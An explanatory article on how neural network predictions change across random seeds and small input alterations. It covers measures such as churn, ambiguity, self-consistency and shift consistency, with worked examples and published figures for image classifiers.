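# Prediction instability across random seeds and data augmentation in neural networks

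## What does it mean for a network's predictions to be unstable?

A neural network's predictions are unstable when its answer to a particular example changes even though nothing relevant to the correct answer has changed. This happens in two main ways. First, two copies of a network trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices of training), can have almost the same accuracy (the share of examples they get right) and still label many individual examples differently. Second, a single trained network can change its answer when someone shifts a photograph by one pixel or slightly alters its contrast.

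That total is of little use to the person a prediction is about. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) consider hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of a serious outcome. Retraining such a model on the same records with a different seed can give the same patient a materially different risk estimate, and therefore a different treatment recommendation.

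### From scores to a predicted class

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, say a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network usually does this by computing one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and converting the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and confidence is the size of that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence this way, but *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) uses the word to mean the gap between the two largest probabilities.

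Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.46 for "cat", 0.43 for "dog" and 0.11 for "fox", so it predicts "cat" with confidence 0.46. A second copy that gives 0.44 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" predicts "dog", although no probability has moved by more than 0.02. If the probability of "cat" instead fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the label would stay the same despite the much larger change. Comparing only labels therefore exaggerates some changes and misses others. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained five copies of a then-standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each copy was right on about 76% of test images, but the labels for individual photographs varied from copy to copy. Even where the copies agreed on the true class, their probabilities for it could be far apart.

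A confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, that is, if about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks they tested were often much more confident than accurate, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that some newer designs are among the best calibrated. Even if the model is calibrated, its confidence comes from one trained copy, so a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of retrained copies would give the same label.

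### One training run, and where chance enters

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A training run starts from some initial weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which uses a small batch of training examples to reduce the network's error. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the run as one update rule applied over and over:

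$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\theta_t;\, \xi_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{T}$ is the update, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is everything random in the next step. The weights after the last step give one trained model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) uses "training configuration" for everything that goes into a run except the seed: the dataset, the network's architecture, the optimisation method and its settings. A configuration defines a distribution of models, and each run draws one model from it.

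Summers and Dinneen (2021) list sources of randomness in training in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The training program draws the starting weights at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. It also shuffles the examples, often before every pass through them, so the make-up of each batch differs from run to run. Data augmentation randomly crops, shifts, mirrors or recolours each training example to stretch a limited dataset further. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of internal units at each step. These techniques are standard, and engineers use them for good reasons, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, but the same randomness that helps a network learn also makes one run differ from the next.

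The remaining source, rounding in computer arithmetic, is easier to overlook because nobody introduces it on purpose. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine their partial results in whatever order they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added up lists of random numbers before and after shuffling them. With a million numbers, the two totals differed by a few parts in a quadrillion. That difference would hardly matter in a single sum, but training feeds the result of each step into the next, so it can grow.

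A seed controls most of this variation. Programs generate "random" numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting point, so the same seed reproduces the same starting weights, shuffles and crops. Researchers can also give each source its own seed and vary one while keeping the others fixed. Summers and Dinneen note that cuDNN, the low-level library they tested, has no seed for rounding differences, so a user can only switch the varying behaviour off, which in their case slowed the operations by roughly 15%. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used neural-network library that its maintainers last updated in October 2025, identical seeds still do not guarantee identical results across software releases or between ordinary and graphics processors.

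### Retraining the model, or altering the input

A network's predictions can be unstable in two separate ways. The label for an input may change when the model is retrained with a different seed, or when the same model is given a slightly altered input, such as a photograph shifted one pixel to the left.

A network's predictions can be stable under retraining but not under changes to the image, or the reverse. If a training procedure has no randomness, every run yields the same model, so retraining never changes a prediction, but that model may still change its label when an image shifts. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, mention a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which describes how much fine and coarse detail the image contains but not where that detail is. Shifting the image doesn't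 affect such a classifier's predictions, whatever its seed, but two training runs could still disagree about many images.

Both properties matter to someone deciding how far to trust a single prediction. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combine them into a score for deciding which cases to send to a human expert. The score reflects how clearly a group of similarly accurate models favours one class, and how much each model's output changes when the numerical representation of the input is slightly perturbed.

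The two questions are easiest to confuse in data augmentation, which is involved in both. During training, augmentation is a source of randomness, since a different seed produces different crops of the same photographs. After training, the same operations can be used to test the network, because they shouldn't change the correct label. A cat moved slightly to the left or shown with a little less contrast is still a cat. In one test of an already trained network, Azulay and Weiss cropped a random square from each photograph, using a recipe that engineers used for training such networks. They then moved the square by one pixel and checked whether the predicted class changed.

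Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task and the size of the change. Mirroring a photograph of a dog preserves the label, but mirroring a handwritten "b" produces something close to a "d". Cropping can remove the part of the picture that identified the object, and Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that moving the crop window by even one pixel swaps one thin strip of border for another. They also ran tests in which they shrank the whole photograph and placed it inside a larger frame, so that shifting it lost nothing. In all their tests, a person could not see the difference between the two images.

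Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of one-pixel shift to every image and counted how often the prediction changed. Fixed or random shifts like these give an estimate of how often ordinary variation, such as a slightly different camera position, alters the result. They differ from adversarial examples, which are made by searching for a small change to an input that makes a particular model fail. A successful search proves that such a change exists near an image, even if it would almost never arise by accident, so a model can do well when tested with ordinary shifts and badly when tested with adversarial examples.

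In a borderline case, the prediction changes even though the trained model and the user's input stay the same. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different serving conditions, such as the number of texts processed together and the precision of the arithmetic. The largest effect came from padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, which changed about 10% of predicted labels in their comparisons. All of those changes occurred in models built on GPT-2, an older language model, when the padding came before the text. Longer padding gave every word in the text a new position number, which altered the network's input without changing the text. Changes to the arithmetic alone, which resemble the rounding differences in training, changed labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

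### Two models with 90 right answers each

If two models each classify 90 of the same 100 images correctly, the number of images they disagree on depends on whether they make the same mistakes. This number can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

Suppose two models each mislabel ten of the same 100 images. At one extreme, they mislabel the same ten and give each image the same wrong label, so they agree on all 100. At the other extreme, the first model mislabels images 1 to 10 and the second mislabels images 11 to 20. They then disagree on those 20 images, because one model is right and the other is wrong on each, and both are right on only 80.

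| Images both models get wrong | Images both get right | Disagreements, two classes | Disagreements, three or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 10 to 15 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The last column has ranges because, with more than two classes, two models can give the same image different wrong labels. One may label a cat "dog" and the other "fox".

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of examples, because whenever they give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements, which researchers call churn, therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove this bound and add that churn can be zero at any level of accuracy, so it has to be measured separately. The bound rises as accuracy falls. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects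 of Random Seeds*, give the example of two copies of a language model that are each 60% accurate and give the same answer on only 20% of examples. This is the most disagreement the bound allows, since the two 40% error rates add up to 80%.

### Why "unstable" is not the same as "wrong"

A network's prediction is unstable if it changes between training runs, for example from right to wrong. A stable prediction can still be wrong every time. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images. One test image got its correct label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. For either image, the chance that two randomly chosen runs include one right and one wrong answer is nearly one half. Someone with a single trained model can't tell from the label alone that another seed could easily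 have changed whether the answer was right.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement and correctness separately. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five different seeds on several language tasks. In one of these, WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On average, a pair of these models agreed on 79.1% of the WiC items, but both were right on only 58.0%. They agreed on the wrong answer for 21.1% of the items, about as many as they disagreed on.

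*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a report on a competition entry, shows the same split in a much more recent system. One submitted model made 35 errors on a 1,000-item test. Retrained versions also got 18 of those items wrong, while the other 17 errors can flip with a change of seed. Retraining with a new seed might fix some of those 17, but it can just as easily introduce errors on items that the submitted model got right, and it is unlikely to fix the other 18.

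When models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because models with the same architecture and training data can make the same mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues raise this problem for systems that pass doubtful cases to a human expert. If the models agree on a wrong answer, a check based on consistency alone may not send the case to the expert.

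## How is prediction instability measured?

Researchers usually measure instability from a table of predictions with one row per test example. Each column holds the predictions from one training run or, when the inputs are altered instead, a single model's predictions for one altered copy of each example. Every measure reduces this table to one number, or to one number per row. Most measures don't use the correct labels, so a network that repeats the same mistakes in every run counts as perfectly stable.

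### Churn across five runs

Suppose that five runs of a two-class network label the same four photographs "cat" or "dog", with these results:

| Photograph | Votes | Pairs of runs that disagree, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4–1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3–2 | 6 |
| 4 | 5–0 | 0 |

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write the churn between models $A$ and $B$, their rate of disagreement on $n$ examples, as

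$$\text{Churn}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_A(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_B(x_i)\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_A(x_i)$ is the class that model $A$ predicts for example $i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Five runs form ten pairs. On photograph 2, one run differs from the other four, so four pairs disagree. On photograph 3, three runs predict one label and the other two predict another, so six pairs disagree. In total, 10 of the 40 comparisons are disagreements, so the average churn is 25%.

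Churn between two models is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of one model that is 90% accurate and another that is 91% accurate, whose churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

Churn doesn't show whether a label changed for better or worse. Bhojanapalli and colleagues partly address this by also calculating churn separately for correctly and incorrectly classified examples. Churn also doesn't show whether the disagreements fall on a few very unstable examples or on many slightly unstable ones.

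### Ambiguity, discrepancy and the Rashomon set

Average churn suits an engineer who is about to replace one run with another and wants to know how many predictions will change. A rejected loan applicant is more likely to ask whether any equally good model would have approved the loan. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, built two measures around that question. They define predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. A model $h$ competes with a baseline model $h_0$ if its error rate $R(h)$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ higher:

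$$\mathcal{S}_\epsilon(h_0) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : R(h) \leq R(h_0) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. Most later work calls this set the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single model from the set replaced the baseline:

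$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{S}_\epsilon(h_0)} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{S}_\epsilon(h_0)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\right]$$

The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the averaging. Ambiguity can count a conflict from a different model on each example, but discrepancy counts only the conflicts from a single model. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, where diagonally opposite corners have the same label. No straight line separates the two labels, and the best linear classifiers get three corners right. There are four of these, each wrong at a different corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But every point gets a wrong label from one of the four,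 so ambiguity is 100%.

In the five-run example, ambiguity is 50%, because two of the four photographs receive conflicting labels. Discrepancy depends on which runs dissent, so the vote counts alone don't determine it. The baseline here is a run that sides with the majority on every photograph. If the same run dissents on photographs 2 and 3, replacing the baseline with it changes two of the four labels, and discrepancy is 50%. If different runs dissent on the two photographs, each replacement changes only one label, and discrepancy is 25%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a study of risk prediction in medicine, lending and criminal justice, found that the two measures can rank real datasets differently, with one dataset having the worst discrepancy and another the worst ambiguity.

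Watson-Daniels and colleagues also use a version of ambiguity without a baseline, which counts an example if any two models in the set disagree about it. The two versions give the same number if the baseline is in the set, because when two models disagree, at least one must differ from the baseline.

Adding models to the set never lowers ambiguity, because any photograph that two models already disagree on stays ambiguous. Average churn can rise or fall, since it is an average over pairs of models. Suppose a sixth run sides with the majority on all four photographs. The votes become 6–0, 5–1, 4–2 and 6–0, and 13 of the 60 comparisons are disagreements, so average churn falls from 25% to about 22% while ambiguity stays at 50%. If the sixth run instead labels photograph 1 differently from the other five, average churn rises to 30% and ambiguity to 75%.

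With enough models, ambiguity therefore includes examples whose predictions rarely change. If one run in 100 labels a photograph differently, two random runs disagree about it only 2% of the time. The photograph's chance of counting as ambiguous is about 5% with five runs but over 99% with 500, so an ambiguity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of models.

One way around this is to ignore conflicts in which only a few models disagree with the rest. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority on a given example. The ratios for the four photographs are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. Their δ-ambiguity is the share of examples whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold δ. When δ is 0, it equals ordinary ambiguity, which is 50% here. Raising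 δ to 0.3 leaves only photograph 3 above the threshold, so δ-ambiguity drops to 25%. Unlike ordinary ambiguity, δ-ambiguity can fall when models join the set, provided δ is above 0.

All of these numbers also depend on which models are in the Rashomon set. A larger tolerance includes more models, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that the results vary considerably with the performance metric that defines "equally good". The choice of data also matters. Marx and colleagues measured error and conflict on the training data, which is reasonable for the simple linear models they studied. A large neural network can label nearly all its training examples correctly, so copies of it would rarely disagree on those examples. Researchers who study neural networks therefore compare them on test data.

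Marx and colleagues could also search the whole set. For each example, they looked for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on it, then checked whether that classifier was accurate enough to belong to the set. Nobody can search the whole set for a large neural network. A handful of runs with different seeds is a small sample from the network's Rashomon set, so the ambiguity measured across those runs is a lower bound on the ambiguity of the whole set.

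### Scores for a single prediction

Churn and ambiguity describe a test set as a whole. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) wanted to score each person in it separately. They trained 100 simple models on different resamples of a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The models all agreed about one defendant but split evenly over another, whose prediction therefore depended on which resample the model was trained on.

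Their score, self-consistency, is the probability that two models from the same training process agree on a given example. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict one class and $B_1$ predict the other, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{SC}} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

A photograph's self-consistency is one minus the share of model pairs that disagree on it. For the four photographs, it is 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 1. The average is 0.75, which is one minus the average churn of 25%, so the two measures contain the same information at different levels of detail. With two classes and many models, the lowest possible self-consistency is close to 0.5, not 0, because about half the pairs agree even when the models are evenly split.

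Miller and Blume developed two similar diagnostics for models that estimate a patient's risk. Their empirical decision flip rate (eDFR) is the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions about a patient when doctors act on any risk at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{eDFR}(x_i,\tau) = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b<b'} \mathbb{1}\left[d_i^{(b)}(\tau) \neq d_i^{(b')}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $d_i^{(b)}(\tau)$ is the decision for patient $i$ in run $b$. eDFR measures changes in decisions when a model is retrained, whereas "flip rate" more often refers to changes in a fixed model's predictions when its input changes. For a yes-or-no decision, eDFR equals one minus the self-consistency computed from the same runs, so it would be 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for the photographs. With 100 runs, its maximum is about 0.505, which occurs when the runs split evenly.

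The second diagnostic, empirical prediction interval width (ePIW), doesn't need a threshold. It is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks:

$$\text{ePIW}(x_i) = Q_{0.975}(\hat{P}_i) - Q_{0.025}(\hat{P}_i)$$

where $\hat{P}_i$ is the list of risks that the runs give patient $i$, and $Q_{0.975}$ is the value below which 97.5% of them fall. Suppose that a patient's risks range from 10% to 30% and half of them lie above 20%. The ePIW is then close to 20 percentage points. If doctors treat at 20%, about half of all pairs of runs lead to different decisions. If they treat at 50%, none do. The spread of risks is the same in both cases, and only the threshold determines whether it affects treatment.

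### Large changes that don't change the label

Churn has a similar weakness, since comparing only labels exaggerates some changes in probability and misses others. The table below compares two cases in which a network's probability for "cat" differs between two runs, with "dog" as the only other class.

| | From 0.51 to 0.49 | From 0.95 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label change? | Yes | No |
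| Total change across both classes | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Surrogate churn | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Symmetric KL divergence | 0.0008 | 0.55 |

Churn counts only changes in the predicted label. Predicted probabilities can also change while the label stays the same, which matters whenever the probabilities are used directly, for example if a hospital ranks patients by risk or sends doubtful cases to a specialist.

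Bhojanapalli and colleagues defined surrogate churn to capture such movements. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the two models' lists of class probabilities for an input $x$, then

$$\text{SChurn}_\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left\lVert \left(\frac{f_1(x)}{\max f_1(x)}\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\frac{f_2(x)}{\max f_2(x)}\right)^{\alpha} \right\rVert_1\right]$$

To calculate it, one divides each list by its largest entry, so that the predicted class gets a 1, and raises every entry to the power $\alpha$. One then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists and halves the total. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. With a very large $\alpha$, every entry below 1 shrinks to almost zero, so only the predicted class counts and the formula gives ordinary churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, so that the smaller probabilities also count, and found that near-ties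 alone did not explain churn.

Surrogate churn is harder to interpret than churn because it isn't a share of examples and can exceed 1. With ten classes, for example, surrogate churn is 4.5 if one model is certain and the other gives every class a probability of 0.1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in the last row of the table, also compares whole lists of probabilities and is averaged over both directions. It depends on the ratios between probabilities, so it can become very large when one model gives a class a probability near zero and the other doesn't. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) reports it alongside churn.

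### How confidence limits churn

Labels and probabilities are connected by a lemma that Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove. In it, a model's confidence $\gamma$ is the gap between its two largest probabilities. The distance $D$ between two models on an input is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each class. The models can predict different classes only if $D$ is larger than the smaller of their two gaps. Averaged over inputs, this gives

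$$\text{Churn} \leq \Pr\left[D > \min(\gamma_1, \gamma_2)\right]$$

To see why, suppose that model 1 predicts "cat" and model 2 predicts "dog". The probability of "cat" is at least $\gamma_1$ higher than that of "dog" in model 1, and at least $\gamma_2$ lower in model 2. The difference between the two probabilities therefore changes by at least $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ from one model to the other. $D$ includes the changes in both probabilities, so it must be at least $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, which is more than either gap alone. For example, if "cat" goes from 0.51 to 0.49 and "dog" from 0.49 to 0.51, each gap is 0.02 and $D$ is 0.04, equal to the sum of the gaps.

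The converse of the lemma is false. When "cat" goes from 0.95 to 0.55, $D$ is 0.80 and the smaller gap is only 0.10, but the label stays the same because both predictions are on the same side of the boundary. The right-hand side of the inequality still counts this input, so it may be much larger than the actual churn. The lemma does show that churn is less likely when the gaps within each model are larger and the distances between models are smaller.

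### New seeds or new training data

Two studies can both report "churn" and mean different things, depending on what changed between the models. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the training data fixed, so their figures measure seed churn, along with any variation from the hardware. For Watson-Daniels and colleagues, churn is what happens when a company updates its model with modified data. Prastalo and Jablonka measure cross-sample churn, the chance that a prediction changes when the training set is replaced by a fresh sample from the same population:

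$$\rho(x) = \Pr_{S_A, S_B}\left[\hat{y}_{S_A}(x) \neq \hat{y}_{S_B}(x)\right]$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are two independently drawn training sets of the same size.

Researchers rarely have a second training set, so they imitate one with the bootstrap. They draw examples at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is just as large. Some examples are drawn several times and others never, so a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples. About 40% of the original examples appear in both of any two samples. Prastalo and Jablonka ran ten retrainings in their main protocol, each with its own bootstrap sample and training seed, so their result combines the effects of both. Cooper and colleagues also define self-consistency over redrawn training data, although the same formula works for runs that differ only in their seed.

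Seed churn and cross-sample churn are not interchangeable, because seed churn measures how arbitrary a prediction is given the data at hand, while cross-sample churn also includes the chance involved in which data were collected. The two kinds of instability overlap, however. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the examples on which models in the Rashomon set disagreed often included most of those whose labels changed after a data update.

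A formal definition for seeds alone comes from Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*. They consider algorithms that predict a number between 0 and 1, such as a risk. Let $F(\mathcal{D}, s)(x)$ be the prediction for case $x$ after training on data $\mathcal{D}$ with seed $s$. The algorithm is random seed $(\epsilon, \delta)$-stable on that data and a given test set if, for every test case $x$,

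$$\Pr_{s,s'}\left(\left|F(\mathcal{D}, s)(x) - F(\mathcal{D}, s')(x)\right| \geq \epsilon\right) \leq \delta$$

In this definition, $\epsilon$ is a difference between predictions, not a tolerance for error rates. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the chance that two random seeds give predictions 0.1 or more apart must be at most 10% for every test case. Stable predictions for most patients therefore can't compensate for unstable ones for a few. The definition limits differences in predictions, not changes in decisions, so an algorithm can satisfy it even if a new seed moves a patient's prediction from 0.51 to 0.49, across a decision threshold of 0.5.

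By Chebyshev's inequality, an algorithm meets the definition if the variance of each prediction between seeds is at most $\delta\epsilon^2/2$. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is a standard deviation of about 0.022. Williams and Schuler prove a different condition, but for these values it requires a negative variance, so no algorithm could meet it. Their main result is about bagging, which averages models trained on many resamples and can make any algorithm of this type seed-stable.

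### How many runs are enough?

A few runs are often enough to estimate average churn, because each pair of runs is compared on the whole test set. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that churn across ten runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.18 percentage points. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each run appears in nine of them. Prastalo and Jablonka calculate their confidence intervals by resampling pairs, which probably makes the intervals somewhat too narrow.

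Scores for individual predictions need more runs. With five runs and two classes, self-consistency can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.4. If each run has a one-in-five chance of giving a photograph the less common label, all five will still agree about a third of the time. Cooper and colleagues typically used 101 models, and Miller and Blume used 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, each end of the 95% range in ePIW depends on only two or three runs.

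Ambiguity is the hardest to measure because it keeps growing as more models are added. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much a small set of models underestimates it, using sparse decision trees, a simple type of model for which an existing algorithm can list the entire Rashomon set. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the full set had more than 2 million trees and an ambiguity of 0.52. A set of 500 trees trained in the ordinary way reached 0.48.

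The small set worked so well because its models were diverse. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues generated artificial data in which half of the test points lay in a region where both labels were equally likely, so good models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 trees on one fixed training set, varying the seed and settings such as tree depth. These trees made similar predictions even in the overlapping region, so an estimate based on them would have badly understated the conflict. An estimate from just 200 trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, came close to the true level of conflict. The experiment used a generous tolerance, admitting trees up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one.

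Banerjee and colleagues similarly found that relatively small groups of language models sent nearly the same cases to human experts as the full collection did.

These results support using a small set of models to check whether any reasonable model would decide a case differently. They don't show that a few seeds are enough, since the experiment that kept the data fixed suggests otherwise. Someone who wants to isolate the effect of the seed can't add diversity by resampling the data, because the result would then also reflect changes in the data. In either case, disagreement between two models shows that a prediction is unstable, but if all the models agree, the set may just lack a model that would disagree.

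### Altering the input

When the model is fixed and the input changes, the simplest measure is again a count of changed labels. Azulay and Weiss call it the probability of a top-1 change, where "top-1" means the class with the highest probability. If $x_i'$ is the altered version of image $x_i$, the estimate is

$$P(\text{top-1 change}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

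This formula gives the flip rate for one particular alteration, such as a one-pixel shift or a change in contrast.

Since this count has the same blind spot as churn, Azulay and Weiss pair it with the mean absolute change in the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, $c_i = \hat{y}(x_i)$:

$$\text{MAC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_{c_i}(x_i) - p_{c_i}(x_i')\right|$$

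If labels flipped only in near-ties, this number would be small. Doubling all of a network's raw scores would make it more confident by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. This could raise or lower the mean absolute change, but the flip rate would stay the same because the top class wouldn't change. The mean absolute change is also an average, so a small change in every image's probabilities can give the same value as a large change in a few.

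Shift consistency is the share of images whose predicted class survives a random shift. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compare each image's prediction before and after one such shift. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares two randomly shifted copies of the same image:

$$\text{Consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta_1,\Delta_2}\,\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(\text{Shift}_{\Delta_1}(x)) = \hat{y}(\text{Shift}_{\Delta_2}(x))\right]$$

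where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two shifts. The results can differ. Suppose that a tenth of all shifts turn a photograph's label from "cat" to "dog". Comparing the original with one shifted copy gives a consistency of 90%. Two shifted copies agree only 82% of the time, because either of them may be the one that flips.

The result also depends on how the image is shifted. Shifting an image to the left leaves a gap on the right. A circular shift fills the gap with the pixels pushed off the left edge, which loses no information but produces an image that a real camera never would. Zhang used circular shifts for CIFAR-10 and moved a cropping window within a larger photograph for ImageNet. Shifts can also be smaller than a pixel, in which case software estimates the values between pixels. Michaeli and Soudry tested a network that scored 100% on whole-pixel circular shifts but only 87.5%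 on half-pixel ones.

Consistency is an average over shifts, so it can be high even if the network misclassifies many images at some position. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also report the share of images that a network classifies correctly at every position in a grid of shifts. One of their unmodified networks had 70.4% accuracy and 83.7% whole-pixel consistency, but it classified only 50.9% of images correctly at every whole-pixel position they tried. Adding positions to a grid can only lower the share of images classified correctly at every position, for the same reason that adding models can only raise ambiguity.

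## How many predictions change when only the seed changes?

In a widely cited 2021 test of image classifiers, a new seed typically moved accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point or less but changed the predicted labels of 6% to 27% of test images. Churn, the share of predictions that change, has since ranged from under 2% to about 35% in fine-tuned language models. The highest figures come partly from runs that failed to learn the task, so churn should be interpreted alongside the spread in accuracy.

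### Image classifiers in 2021

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a standard image network ten times on each of five datasets, with new starting weights, batches and data augmentation in every run. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and iNaturalist (plants and animals sorted by species).

| Dataset | Accuracy, with standard deviation between runs | Churn | Churn on images a run gets right | Churn on images a run gets wrong | Surrogate churn |
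|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% ± 0.1 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% | 6.4% |
| SVHN | 87.2% ± 0.4 | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% ± 0.1 | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% ± 0.2 | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% | 37.2% |
| iNaturalist | 61.0% ± 0.3 | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% | 71.3% |

ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 photographs. Two runs with different seeds typically differed by fewer than 100 in how many photographs they labeled correctly, but they gave different labels to about 7,600.

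If one ImageNet run labels a photograph correctly, a second run gives it a different label 5.9% of the time. If the first run is wrong, that figure is 44.8%. The first run is right and the second wrong on about 4.5% of all photographs (5.9% of the 76% that the first gets right), and the reverse happens about as often, so exactly one run is right on roughly 9% of photographs. On another 6%, both are wrong but choose different labels. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so two wrong runs have fewer labels to choose from, and in nearly all of its disagreements one run is right.

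Surrogate churn, which also counts changes in the smaller probabilities, is only slightly higher than churn on CIFAR-10 but more than twice as high on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs therefore keep the same predicted label while the predicted probabilities change. The 71% surrogate churn on iNaturalist is harder to interpret because small changes across thousands of species add up.

These figures depend on training choices as well as the dataset. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues left out weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, churn on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.7% to 8.4% and accuracy fell to 91.6%. Churn is close to the error rate on both CIFAR datasets but well below it on ImageNet. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) predicts that the two rates will be close when the combined predictions of many runs are well calibrated.

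Even a very lucky seed has only a modest effect on accuracy. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 10,000 short training runs on CIFAR-10, each with a different seed. Their accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. That 1.8-point gap is less than a third of the churn between two ordinary runs in the table, although the two figures come from different networks.

### Language models fine-tuned with different seeds

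Engineers usually build a text classifier by taking a model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so most of the evidence on language models comes from changing the seed at this stage.
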